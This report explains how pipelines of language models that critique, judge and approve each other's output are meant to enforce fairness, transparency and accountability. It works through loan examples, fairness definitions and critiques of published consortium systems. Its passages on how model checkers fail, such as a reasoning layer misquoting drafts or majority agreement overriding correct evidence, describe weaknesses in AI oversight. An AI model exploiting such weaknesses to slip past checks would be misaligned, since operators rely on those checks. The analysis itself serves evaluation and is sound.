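# How fairness, transparency and accountability are enforced when language models check one another

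## Principles, models and roles in a checking pipeline

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and writes text in reply. Some AI systems use several models on one job, with one writing an answer and others criticising it, scoring it, correcting it or deciding whether it goes out. Such a system is a pipeline, a series of model calls linked so that the output of one is the input of another. Its builders often say that the checking enforces responsible AI, a loose family of principles about how organisations should build and use these systems. Lists of these principles vary. Stryker (2024), in *What is responsible AI?*, gives IBM's, which includes transparency, fairness, robustness and privacy. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, has a longer list that includes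 accountability. Fairness, transparency and accountability matter most in this report.

A program cannot test fairness, transparency or accountability as they stand, because an instruction such as "be fair" gives no criterion that a draft can pass or fail. Adding more parts to a system does not automatically build in these principles either. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems that automate data analysis and found that over 90% had no explicit mechanism for trust and safety.

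### One loan application

In an invented example, a self-employed courier asks a bank for a three-year loan of $12,000 to buy a van, and the bank runs the application through a pipeline.

The generator, the model that produces the first answer, reads the form, the bank statements and the credit report. It drafts a refusal on the ground that the applicant has no employer. The critic compares the draft with the file and comments that the statements show 26 months of steady deposits, which the draft doesn't mention. The judge, a model that returns a verdict against stated criteria, then checks the draft. Suppose the bank has two rules. Every reason for refusal must cite a figure in the file, and no reason may rest on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or on an obvious stand-in for one. The draft fails the first rule. The refiner, which rewrites an output in response to a judge's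 findings, writes a new draft that approves the loan and cites the deposits. The approver then releases the letter or blocks it.

Critics, judges and approvers are all checkers, but they have different powers. A later model can ignore a critic's comment, and a judge's verdict has no effect unless something later in the pipeline acts on it. Only the approver can stop the letter, so a pipeline enforces nothing if its approver passes everything, however good its critic is.

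Real systems often divide the work differently. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit-assessment pipeline in which some models tidy the applicant's data, others estimate risk and reward, and a "decision orchestrator" gives the final answer. The models are general-purpose ones (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3 70B) with assigned roles. According to the paper, the later layers validate the earlier assessments, but no separate model acts as judge.

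### Four layouts

The models checking the courier's file could be arranged in several ways. The simplest is a sequence, in which each model works on the previous model's output. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, calls this layout a chain and notes that it has low overhead but lets errors propagate. If the generator mistakes monthly income for yearly income and the critic sees only the draft, the critic will comment on the wrong number.

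Tran and Kiela (2026) state the same worry formally in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let C be the whole file, M the message one model passes on, and Y the right answer. Since M comes from C alone, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I is the amount of information two things share. A summary therefore limits how well a checker that reads nothing else can perform, however skilled it is. But this argument assumes a reader who makes perfect use of C, and models often read long files badly. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a good summary can then beat a poor reading of the whole file.

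In a rewrite loop, the judge's findings go back to the refiner, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes or the attempts run out. If the loop outputs its last attempt when they run out, it releases a draft that never passed. A careful bank would send that file to a person instead.

In a consortium, several models answer the same prompt separately, and another model, the reasoning layer, compares their answers and issues the final one. For example, five models might each decide the courier's application without seeing the others' work. A three-to-two split is a useful warning that the case is hard. Unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct decision than it seems, because the models may have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Tran and Kiela tested several variants, including one in which a judge picks the best of several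 independent answers. In another, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the whole question, and an aggregator combines what they write.

In the last layout, discussion, the models again answer separately, but then each reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds. These revisions can correct a model's misreading of the deposits, but they can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one.

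All four use more computation than a single call, so when a builder reports that adding checkers improved the output, the extra computation may explain the improvement. Tran and Kiela gave one model and several multi-model layouts the same budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on questions that require combining several facts. At every budget except the smallest, the single model did best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best. The study used general models with role prompts, not specialists fine-tuned for their roles, and newer models have since overtaken them. It also scored answers for correctness, not fairness.

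### Where the designs came from

The best-known early example of a model criticising text against written principles is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers prompted a model with requests designed to draw out harmful replies, then asked the same model to criticise each reply according to a principle picked at random from a short list, and to revise it. After several rounds, they fine-tuned a model on the revised replies. In a further stage, a model chose the better of two replies according to a principle, and those choices trained a scoring model that guided more training. The researchers say they chose the principles, about ten in all, in a fairly ad hoc way. All of this checking took place during training, so no critic reviewed the finished model's replies before they reached users.

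Checking at the moment of use came soon after, in March 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for at most four rounds, with no fine-tuning. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. But GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the mathematics problems both before and after, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points, because the model could often repair errors that it could not find.

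Two months later, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly with three copies of a ChatGPT model over two rounds and again without fine-tuning. On arithmetic, a single copy got 67.0% right, a majority vote among copies 69.0%, and debate 81.8%, so the copies gained more from reading each other's work than from voting. Du and colleagues also found the models rather "agreeable", and got better answers from prompts that made them more stubborn.

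Over the same period, models began to judge other models' work, largely because human graders are slow and expensive. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference and reported a 68% to 82% correlation with people's choices, depending on the task. By 2026, Tran and Kiela described using a model as a judge as standard practice, and *Beyond Sentiment* (2026), which draws business advice from customer reviews, treated generator, critic and judge as a familiar division of labour. The judge in Tran and Kiela's experiments was given the correct answer, but a judge in a loan pipeline can't be, because nobody yet knows whether the courier will repay.

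### Specialists and role prompts

Constitutional AI changed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, while Self-Refine and debate changed only the text given to the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. To make a specialist judge, the bank might collect several thousand past decisions, each with a compliance officer's verdict, and train the model until its verdicts resemble the officers'. The specialist then applies the officers' standard without needing it in the prompt, but it will also have picked up any bad habits they had.

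A role prompt is only text placed ahead of the input. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) includes a typical example, which describes the model as "an impartial judge", lists qualities to consider, and contains instructions to avoid favouring long answers and to give a brief thought followed by yes or no. The system uses the same general-purpose model elsewhere as its "scientist", so only the prompt makes it a judge.

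Builders tend to describe both role-prompted and fine-tuned checkers as teams of specialised agents, so a reader has to look at the methods to learn which kind they used. The difference matters to the whole case for checking, because four role prompts on one model all use the same weights, and a gap in the model's knowledge of self-employment may well show up in all four replies. Fine-tuning might make the checkers differ more, but specialists trained from a common base still share that base, and only experiments can show whether it helps. Prompts are easier to audit, since an auditor can read one in a minute. A standard learned through fine-tuning is much harder to inspect, and may come from thousands of examples. Bai and colleagues made a similar complaint about training on tens of thousands of human ratings, whose combined effect nobody can summarise.

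### Fairness as something to compute

Somebody has to pick a definition of fairness before a judge or an auditor can test for it. Suppose the pipeline has decided 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups, and (unrealistically) that everyone knows who would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default | Of these, approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
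| Group A (100) | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| Group B (100) | 40 | 32 | 60 | 12 | 44 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Here the rates are 56% and 44%, so the pipeline fails. It also narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, a rough legal guideline that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. The ratio is about 79% (44/56).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed an alternative called equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. The pipeline meets this requirement exactly. In each group, it approved 80% of the people who would repay (48/60 in group A and 32/40 in group B) and 20% of those who would default (8/40 in group A and 12/60 in group B).

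The same 200 decisions are fair by one definition and unfair by the other, and better models would not remove the conflict. A group's approval rate equals its true-positive rate times the share who would repay, plus its false-positive rate times the share who would default. That is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for group A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 for group B. When the shares differ, both definitions can hold only if the pipeline approves good and bad risks at the same rate, which would make it useless. If the bank equalized approval rates by approving twelve more people from group B, at least four of them would default, because only eight of the people it had refused would repay. Group B's false-positive rate would then rise to at least 16/60, or about 27%, while group A's stayed at 20%.

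Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates match. It also rules out even a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups. But equalized odds has a weakness too, because it treats the "would repay" column as a fair standard even when discrimination has affected it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an employer who rejects a qualified person out of prejudice, after which that person defaults on a loan. The default is recorded accurately, but it resulted from discrimination.

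Their own definition concerns individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same probability had this person belonged to a different group. In symbols, where A is the protected attribute, X the rest of the file, U the unseen background facts about the person and Ŷ the decision:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "set to". To compute the right-hand side, an analyst infers the background facts from the file, changes the attribute, and works out how the change affects everything the attribute influences. That last step needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars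 overcharges members of that race even if it never looks at race, so deleting the protected attribute from the file does not remove the unfairness.

Few pipelines come with a causal model, so testers usually change the name or the stated sex and run the file again. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses a similar test to explain counterfactual fairness, in which a loan decision must stay the same when race or gender changes and all other attributes stay constant. This test is weaker than the causal one. It would clear the insurer, for example, because the car's colour would be held constant. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) swapped names in loan, hiring and medical files given to general models. They state that their method is not Kusner's and add that a name also signals social class. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically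 Demographic Parity*, argued that any procedure meeting the causal definition also meets demographic parity, and that one meeting demographic parity needs only a trivial change to meet the causal definition. If so, Hardt and colleagues' objections to demographic parity also apply to counterfactual fairness.

The swap is practical because a checker can run it on a single application. Approval rates are calculated across a batch, so a judge that reads only one application cannot check them. Equalized odds also requires repayment records, which the bank never gets for applicants it rejected.

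Swap tests need a baseline, because a language model may give two different answers to an identical file. When Jajoo and colleagues changed applicants from male to female in their pipeline, 14 of 115 outcomes changed and accuracy fell from 65.22% to 58.26%. The 14 changes should be compared with the number that occur between two runs with no swap. Even that comparison can mislead if the two sides use different numbers of scores. Morla and colleagues used six names per file, and in an early draft they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two repeat runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial bias. They later proved that, with normally distributed scores and no bias, the expected ratio is about 2.25, because six draws tend to spread wider than two.

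### Records, reasons and who must answer

A pipeline can supply two kinds of transparency separately: a record of what happened and an explanation of how and why it happened. NIST uses "transparency" for "what happened" in a system, "explainability" for "how" and "interpretability" for "why". In the courier's case, the record of what happened is the trace, which stores each model's input, output and stated reasons. It would show that the generator proposed a refusal, the critic pointed to the deposits and the judge failed the draft. The bank can check this record for completeness.

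Explaining why a model made a decision is harder, even though the trace is full of sentences that look like explanations. When a model writes that it refused a loan because debts were too high, the trace proves only that the model wrote this, not that the debts drove the decision. Changing only the applicant's name can test the stated reason. If the model refuses the file under one name, citing debt, but reliably approves the identical file under another, then debt was at most part of the reason. Longer explanations from more checkers do not help, since each is another text whose relation to the decision is unknown.

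Accountability has a similar split. Engineers often use the word to mean finding the component at fault, as *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) does. With a good trace, they can try to do this directly by replaying a component's recorded input with only the demographic signal changed. Morla and colleagues define the component's disparity as how far its output then moves. They have not applied this measure component by component, and each of their own tests was a single model call. There may also be no single component at fault. If the generator overlooks the deposits, the critic points them out and the judge approves the refusal anyway, then either a better generator or a better judge would have saved the courier's loan.

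The courier cares about the other sense of accountability, which is who has to answer for the refusal. Stryker asks for clear lines of accountability, so that someone can be "held responsible for the outcomes of AI systems". NIST says that accountability presupposes transparency, and that transparency covers who made each decision about a system's deployment and use. A judge model cannot decide an appeal in a way that binds the bank, and it cannot pay compensation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, puts its duty on the creditor, however many models read the file. The bank's engineers may be able to use a trace that attributes the error to the critic to find what to repair, but the courier still needs the name of an officer or office at the bank with the power to reverse the decision.

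## Systems described by their builders

A group led from Old Dominion University in Virginia, with co-authors at Deloitte, Accenture and several smaller firms, has applied the same consortium design to many tasks. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design and illustrates it with five of these tasks: writing news podcasts, reading muscle-reflex recordings, grading gum disease from photographs, diagnosing psychiatric disorders and classifying radio signals.

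The builders give the design two goals, explainability and responsibility. They use "explainability" to mean that a person can see how an answer was reached, including the alternatives and the doubts. They use "responsibility" to mean that the answer is subject to controls, which cover safety, policy compliance, bias, accountability and auditing. The consortium is meant to provide explainability, and the reasoning layer is meant to provide responsibility.

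### How the consortium works

1. A controlling program writes one prompt and sends it, with the same input, to every model. Because the inputs are identical, any difference between the answers should come from the models themselves. This supports transparency, since a reader can compare like with like.
2. Each model answers without seeing the others' output. Isolation keeps one model's mistake from spreading to the rest and makes disagreement a usable sign of doubt, which again is a matter of transparency.
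3. The program keeps every draft word for word. An auditor can then see what each model proposed and what the final answer left out, so the stored drafts serve both transparency and accountability.
4. The reasoning layer receives the drafts, the original task and any policy rules. It compares the drafts, drops unsupported claims, settles conflicts and issues the answer. Bandara and colleagues call it the "sole decision authority". The purpose is accountability and safety: the builders have one place to put their rules and one place to look after a failure.

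In the courier's loan pipeline, this reasoning layer would judge, refine and approve the answer, and no other checker would examine its work. The generic code in the paper runs three models, adds their answers to the task, runs the reasoning layer and returns whatever it produces. It has no branch for withholding an answer or sending the file to a person. The reasoning layer can recommend a human review in its text, but the review happens only if someone reads the recommendation and acts on it.

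Isolation stops models from copying each other, but it doesn't rule out correlated errors.

Of the three goals, the design supports fairness least. Bandara and colleagues say the reasoning layer reduces bias, but none of the prompts they print for the five jobs mentions protected groups or any test of equal treatment. They mostly use "bias" to mean the quirks of a single model or human observer. A majority vote can override one model's quirk, but it preserves the problem if all the models treat a group badly.

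The podcast job shows how much the design relies on agreement among drafts. Its three writers are general models (Llama-4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) with role prompts and no fine-tuning, working from the same news articles about an immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina. The reasoning layer's prompt lists only the topic and the three drafts as inputs, and includes an instruction to rely only on the drafts. The layer therefore can't check a claim against the articles and has to judge it by how many drafts contain it.

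The final script in Bandara and colleagues' example contradicts their claim that only information with consistent support across the drafts survives. It keeps social-media videos of arrests, which appear only in the GPT-5 draft, but drops advocates' concern about racial profiling, which appears only in the Llama draft. The Llama model may have invented that line, but if it came from the articles, the reasoning layer removed the only mention of race in any of the drafts.

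### A diagnosis from three lines of conversation

The psychiatric pipeline has three specialist models, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2, all fine-tuned on conversations between psychiatrists and patients. Its reasoning layer is a general model with a role prompt. The entire conversation in the published example consists of a patient reporting flashbacks from an accident, the doctor asking about avoiding reminders, and the patient reporting avoiding driving and loud noises. The recorded diagnosis is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), code 309.81 in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses.

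Llama-3 answered PTSD with no code, Mistral answered PTSD with the code 309.8, and Qwen2 answered "Unknown". The reasoning layer chose PTSD. This answer matches the file and the disagreement is recorded, so on the surface the design did what its builders promise.

The trouble starts with the specialists' prompt, which contains an instruction not to express uncertainty unless no DSM-5 diagnosis applies. It also requires a fixed format of one disorder and one code. A specialist that leans slightly towards PTSD therefore has to write the same thing as one that is sure of it. Bandara and colleagues describe the consortium as making uncertainty explicit, but here the prompt strips uncertainty out of each answer, and only disagreement between answers can reveal it. (Their prompts for the reflex and dental jobs have the opposite instruction, to state any uncertainty.)

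The reasoning layer had to guess why Qwen2 answered "Unknown". It suggested that Qwen2 might be more cautious than the other models or need more symptoms, although under Qwen2's prompt "Unknown" should mean that no diagnosis fits. The reasoning layer was also instructed to treat "Unknown" as lower confidence, so Qwen2's dissent counted for less whatever the reason for it.

"Unknown" may even have been the best of the three answers. The reasoning layer's output included the points that acute stress disorder looks similar but occurs within a month of the trauma, and that the conversation gives no dates. A psychiatrist could have asked when the accident happened. The output added that PTSD typically lasts longer, which doesn't help date the accident. It also listed five kinds of evidence for PTSD and stated that a diagnosis needs some symptoms from each, but concluded that the patient had the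 necessary symptoms after finding only three of the five. It counted Mistral's code in favour of the diagnosis, although the last digit was missing.

The record is also unclear about which model made the decision. The figure labels the reasoning layer as OpenAI's o3, while the caption and text name gpt-oss, another OpenAI model. OpenAI offers o3 only through its own servers, but anyone can run gpt-oss on a local machine. A hospital with this record could not tell a patient whether the conversation had been sent outside the hospital. The podcast prompt contains a similar error. It refers to a draft from Anthropic, but the third draft came from Llama.

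Another problem with this demonstration is that Llama-3 and Mistral may have been trained on the conversation. Two months earlier, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) had published it with its correct answer in *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, as a sample of their training data. They used two-thirds of about 2,000 records for training and the rest for validation and testing. If this record was in the training portion, the models may have remembered the answer.

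### A radio signal and a misquoted witness

The radio pipeline classifies spectrograms, pictures that show a signal's strength across time and frequency. Its specialists are fine-tuned models that accept images. Each should name a known kind of signal, such as WiFi or Bluetooth, or return "Unknown" if none fits. "Unknown" is also a finding, because an unknown signal on a 5G network could be an intruder.

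The figure records three predictions and the reasoning layer's discussion of them. Leaving out stray formatting marks, they compare as follows.

| Specialist | Recorded prediction | Reasoning layer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | "SSVT unknow" | SSVT, but unsure |
| Qwen | "SSVT unknow" | SSVT, and confident |
| Llama-Vision | "unknown" | Does not identify anything |

Pixtral and Qwen gave the same answer, with the same misspelling. The reasoning layer quoted Pixtral correctly but reported that Qwen "just says" SSVT, and it used Qwen's supposed confidence as its main argument for SSVT.

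The reasoning layer also expanded the label SSVT to "Sudden Signal Variation Transient" and described it as a type of radio anomaly. That phrase doesn't appear in the three predictions or the printed prompts, and SSVT isn't among the example classes. The layer's prompt bans outside domain knowledge. A few sentences after giving this definition, the layer proposed checking whether SSVT is a standard term.

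The misquotation matters to the result because all three recorded predictions contain some form of "unknown", so they agree that the signal is unfamiliar. Bandara and colleagues write that signals consistently classified as unknown receive a high-confidence anomaly label. Here the reasoning layer instead tentatively classified the signal as SSVT and recommended further analysis. That recommendation reduces the harm a wrong classification could do, but the figure doesn't give the true label, so readers can't tell whether SSVT was right.

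Someone may have mistyped Qwen's answer when preparing the figure, and the reasoning layer may have seen a plain "SSVT". A security team reading such a log would have the same doubt, because the drafts conflict with the reasoning layer's account of them and nothing in the pipeline compares the two. A program that matched quotations against the stored drafts would have caught this conflict. A stronger reasoning model would probably misquote less often, but the pipeline would still have no way to detect the remaining errors. Storing the drafts is still useful, because without them a reader would have only the reasoning layer's version.

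### When the lone specialist is right

The gum-disease example includes a reference answer, and it shows that trusting agreement among models can lead to errors. Three fine-tuned image models graded the teeth in one photograph from 0 (healthy) to 3 (severe). According to the reference, the worst inflammation was in the lower jaw, where four teeth were at grade 3 and two at grade 2.

Only Llama-Vision reported on the lower jaw. It found all six inflamed teeth and graded four of them correctly, but it also listed an upper-jaw tooth. Pixtral and Qwen2 reported nothing about the lower jaw, which could mean that they detected no disease there or that they did not assess it. The reasoning layer therefore rated the lower-jaw findings as less reliable. It diagnosed mild-to-moderate gingivitis with high confidence based on the upper teeth, but suggested that a clinician or another image should settle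 the question of the lower jaw.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the upper jaw. The majority was wrong about one tooth, which Pixtral correctly put at grade 1 and the other two models put at grade 2.

The builders chose these three examples to show the design working, but in each one the reasoning layer gave agreement more weight than the evidence justified. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

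### What the fine-tuning added

The group's specialists start as open models that anyone can download. The builders adapt them with QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation (the LoRA part), a matrix W of the model's weights stays fixed and training adjusts only a correction to it, so that the model computes with

W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000. The Q stands for quantisation, which here means storing the fixed weights in only 4 bits each to save memory. The small trained correction is an adapter, and a builder can keep several for one model and switch between them.

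Each training record for the psychiatric specialists contained a conversation, the doctor's reasoning and the final diagnosis. Bandara and colleagues print answers to six short conversations, two per model, from before and after this training. The untuned model already pointed to the right disorder in all six. Fine-tuning shortened the answers from a paragraph or more to a single line and usually added a diagnostic code. The code was correct in four cases, lacked a digit in one and was absent in one.

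Fine-tuning also removed some sensible caution. Before it, Mistral wrote that a definitive diagnosis of PTSD requires a comprehensive evaluation by a professional, and Qwen2 added a similar warning to a diagnosis of anxiety. Neither warning appeared afterwards. Bandara and colleagues describe the overall change as a substantial increase in diagnostic accuracy, but the six examples can't support that claim because they contain no wrong diagnosis for fine-tuning to correct. The examples do show that the specialists learned a format that doesn't allow them to express doubt.

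A sixth of 2,000 records is about 330 test cases, enough to report how often each specialist, a simple majority vote and the complete pipeline reached the right diagnosis. The paper reports none of these figures and no ratings from clinicians. It describes the training curves, which track how well the model predicts the training and validation text. It concludes from these curves that the model generalises "without overfitting", but also that there are signs of overfitting.

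Two companion papers on medical images have similar gaps. *Standardization of Neuromuscular Reflex Analysis* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes specialist models fine-tuned on about 1,200 recordings of the H-reflex, a muscle's response to electrical stimulation of its nerve. It gives before-and-after examples but no accuracy figures. It reports a training time of 1,627 seconds and peak reserved memory of 14.605 GB. The psychiatric paper gives the same numbers for different models and data. Two separate training runs are unlikely to match to the last digit, so at least one paper has probably reused figures from another run.

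*Proof-of-TBI* (Gore, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), on mild traumatic brain injury, comes closest to a proper test. It includes a conventional image classifier as a baseline and a chart of one fine-tuned specialist model's right and wrong answers. But the labels in its examples are types of MRI scan, such as scans taken before or after injection of a contrast agent. A model can learn to recognise these types without learning anything about whether the patient has a brain injury. The paper shows the full consortium working on only one scan.

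The baseline matters because fine-tuning for medicine doesn't reliably improve medical judgement. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) compared medically fine-tuned image-and-text models with the general models they came from. The apparent gains from fine-tuning were confined to simpler diagnostic tasks, and the models often scored close to chance on tasks that required clinical knowledge. Small changes to the prompt also produced large changes in accuracy. The study tested single models rather than a consortium, but it gives a reason to doubt that three medically fine-tuned models have more medical knowledge than three general ones.

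A convincing test of the psychiatric pipeline would run the same unseen conversations through the best specialist alone, a majority vote, the untuned models with the reasoning layer, and the complete system. It would also need a single model with the same computing budget, because Tran and Kiela found that extra computation can account for apparent gains from extra models. Clinicians who did not know which system had produced each answer could rate the explanations. To test fairness, the testers would need to measure error rates by patient group, or swap names and stated sex and use repeat runs for comparison. The demonstrations so far show that the design can be built and that it records disagreement, but they do not measure whether patients would get better or fairer diagnoses.

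### Agentsway

The group has also proposed the consortium as a general safeguard for teams of AI agents. *Agentsway* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of software development in which one person supervises agents that plan the work, write prompts, write code, test it and fine-tune models. The person approves each plan before work begins and reviews the prompts. Any agent can send its question to a consortium of fine-tuned models, such as Llama-3, Pixtral and Qwen, and a reasoning layer turns their answers into a plan or other output.

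After each development cycle, the fine-tuning agents collect the prompts, code changes, test results and human comments, and use them to train the models further. The specialists could learn a company's standards this way, but also its mistakes. If flawed code passes the tests and the supervisor misses the flaw, the code becomes a training example, and all the models in the consortium may learn the same flaw.

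The demonstration is a tool that summarises legal cases. The planning agent's proposal for it received an average of 4.7 out of 5 for coherence, correctness and readiness, but *Agentsway* does not report who the raters were or how many took part. The tool does not test fine-tuning, because the coding agent's prompt rules it out and names GPT-4o, a general model, as the summariser. The paper's evidence that fine-tuning works is a set of training curves from a different task, finding security threats in diagrams. The evaluation therefore shows that an agent can write a plausible plan, but it does not test the consortium's contribution.

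### BaseCamp

*BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful version for DNA sequencing. A chain of established programs does the analysis, turning raw sequencer output into a list of genetic variants, the places where a sample differs from a reference. Six agents choose the settings, interpret the quality reports and decide what a person needs to look at.

The specialists are trained on a laboratory's own records, which pair quality reports, alignment statistics and filter settings with the decisions staff made and, where someone wrote them down, the reasons. The builders use Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 as base models and gpt-oss as the reasoning layer, and train one adapter for each of four functions, such as quality control or monitoring. The test records come from different sequencing runs than the training records, a sensible precaution against rewarding models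 that have only memorised a batch.

It is less clear how these adapters form a consortium. One passage describes several models, each fine-tuned for a different aspect of the work, answering the same question. Another describes a single base model kept in memory while the system swaps adapters at each stage. If each adapter is fine-tuned for a different stage, only one of them is specialized for a question about filtering variants, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three adapters specialized for filtering would be.

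Some of the changes since the December 2025 design are improvements. The variant-calling agent's prompt allows it to report insufficient context and pass the decision to a person, whereas the psychiatric prompt suppressed doubt. People must approve a filtered set of variants before later stages use it. The agent must also produce a ledger of every filter, the reason for it and the number of variants it removed. Filtered variants otherwise leave no trace, so the ledger gives a reviewer something specific to question.

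The paper's sample output shows how disagreement should be handled. The models disagree on whether a variant needs at least 8 or at least 10 supporting reads (sequenced fragments of DNA). The lower threshold keeps more true variants but also more false ones. The reasoning layer chooses 8, gives its reason, and reports the disagreement to the supervisor because the choice affects the result. This is better than taking a majority vote without reporting the disagreement, but the reasoning layer still decides first, and a busy supervisor may simply accept its choice.

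The numbers in this sample are illustrative, and so are the main results. In the September 2026 version, the results table gives 99.1% agreement between the agent's variant sets and those of experts, but labels its values as placeholders. The table of anomaly detection rates has the same label, and one caption describes the plotted values as "pending measurement". Even so, the discussion cites the 99.1% as evidence that the agents reproduce expert outcomes. Placeholders are normal in a draft, but they should not be quoted as measurements of the system's performance.

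The text also reports that bioinformaticians rated the agent's settings at 4.6 out of 5, without giving the number of raters or comparing the score with ratings of human work.

Bandara and colleagues also note that the comparison reflects the habits of one laboratory, and they do not claim that the agents choose better settings than experts. They usefully propose looking only at cases where the expert departed from the laboratory's default settings. If staff use the defaults most of the time, a system that always returned the defaults would agree with them most of the time without exercising any judgement.

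### An ethics prototype and a fairness proposal

In *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024), de Cerqueira, Agbese and colleagues built a prototype that gave general models different roles, without fine-tuning them, and had them discuss real cases from a public database of AI incidents before writing software in response. The discussions included bias detection, consent and legal compliance. The system produced about 2,000 lines of code per case, compared with about 80 in the baseline trials, but the amount of code doesn't measure fairness, transparency or accountability.

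More code is not evidence of more ethical software, because several models talking over several rounds will write more than one model answering once, and a good test for unequal approval rates might take ten lines. A better comparison would run both versions on the same applicants and measure the difference in error rates between groups. The researchers also found that problems with integrating the code and managing its dependencies could limit its use.

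Vakali and Dimitriadis proposed FAIRTOPIA in 2025, a design centred on fairness in which agents act as "fairness guardians" and watch an AI system at every stage, from the data through the model to its use. Guardians with access to a whole batch of loan decisions could compare approval rates, which Bandara and colleagues' reasoning layer cannot do from a single application. But FAIRTOPIA is a position paper with a general algorithm, and anyone building the system would still have to choose a definition of fairness.

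## What theory says about combining checked parts

Computer scientists have proved that parts that are each fair when tested separately can form an unfair system, so finding a generator, a critic and a judge fair on their own doesn't show that the pipeline they form is fair. Most of the proofs concern classifiers, programs that give each person a yes or a no, so they apply to language models only as far as the models behave like those classifiers.

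### Fair checks that widen a gap

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, work mainly with individual fairness, the requirement that similar people have similar chances. They assume that each task comes with a distance D(u, v) between any two people, running from 0 for people who are equal for the task to 1 for people who are as different as possible. If p_u is the probability that a classifier approves person u, the classifier is individually fair when every pair of people satisfies

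|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Suppose two loan applicants are 0.4 apart on a measure of how different they are, and a check is fair if their chances of passing differ by no more than that. A check that passes the stronger applicant with probability 0.9 and the weaker one with probability 0.5 is fair, because the gap is exactly 0.4. The bank then adds a second check with the same probabilities and requires applicants to pass both. If the checks make their random choices independently, the chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.25. The gap is now 0.56, so the combined process is unfair even though each check is fair on its own.

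The reason is simple algebra:

p_u² − p_v² = (p_u − p_v)(p_u + p_v)

Repeating a check widens the gap whenever the two applicants' chances of passing add up to more than 1. In this example, a third check widens the gap to 0.60. The gap stays above the permitted 0.4 until the ninth check, when the stronger applicant's chance of passing every check has fallen to 0.39 and the weaker one's is close to zero.

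When applicants need only one yes, perhaps from either of two banks, the condition is reversed, and the gap between two applicants widens if their chances add up to less than 1. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, chances of 0.5 and 0.01 become 0.75 and about 0.02. They prove that fair classifiers with this defect exist for any distance measure that places at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. They do not show that most combinations are unfair. They also prove that if everyone already has at least an even chance of one yes, adding another fair classifier that gives everyone at least an even chance does not make the outcome unfair.

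### The same pass rates with a different overlap

Two groups can pass a combined check at different rates even when no checker favours either group. In this invented example, two checkers both examine 100 people from each group. They pass the same people in group A but decide independently of each other in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the income checker | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the identity checker | 50 | 50 |
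| Pass both | 50 | 25 |
| Pass at least one | 50 | 75 |

Both checkers satisfy demographic parity, but a pipeline that requires both to pass an applicant approves group A at twice the rate of group B. With the same checkers, if one pass is enough, the pipeline approves group B at the higher rate. If all 200 people would repay, the approval rates are also true-positive rates, so the pipeline fails equalized odds as well.

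Dwork and Ilvento give the general condition for parity in a pipeline of two checkers. Let p and p′ be one person's chances of passing the first and second checkers. Each checker has parity if its average chance is the same in both groups. Parity for the pipeline also requires the average of p × p′ to match, which parity for each checker doesn't guarantee. Suppose half the people in group A have p = p′ = 1 and the rest have p = p′ = 0, while everyone in group B has p = p′ = 0.5. Both checkers have parity, but the average product is 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

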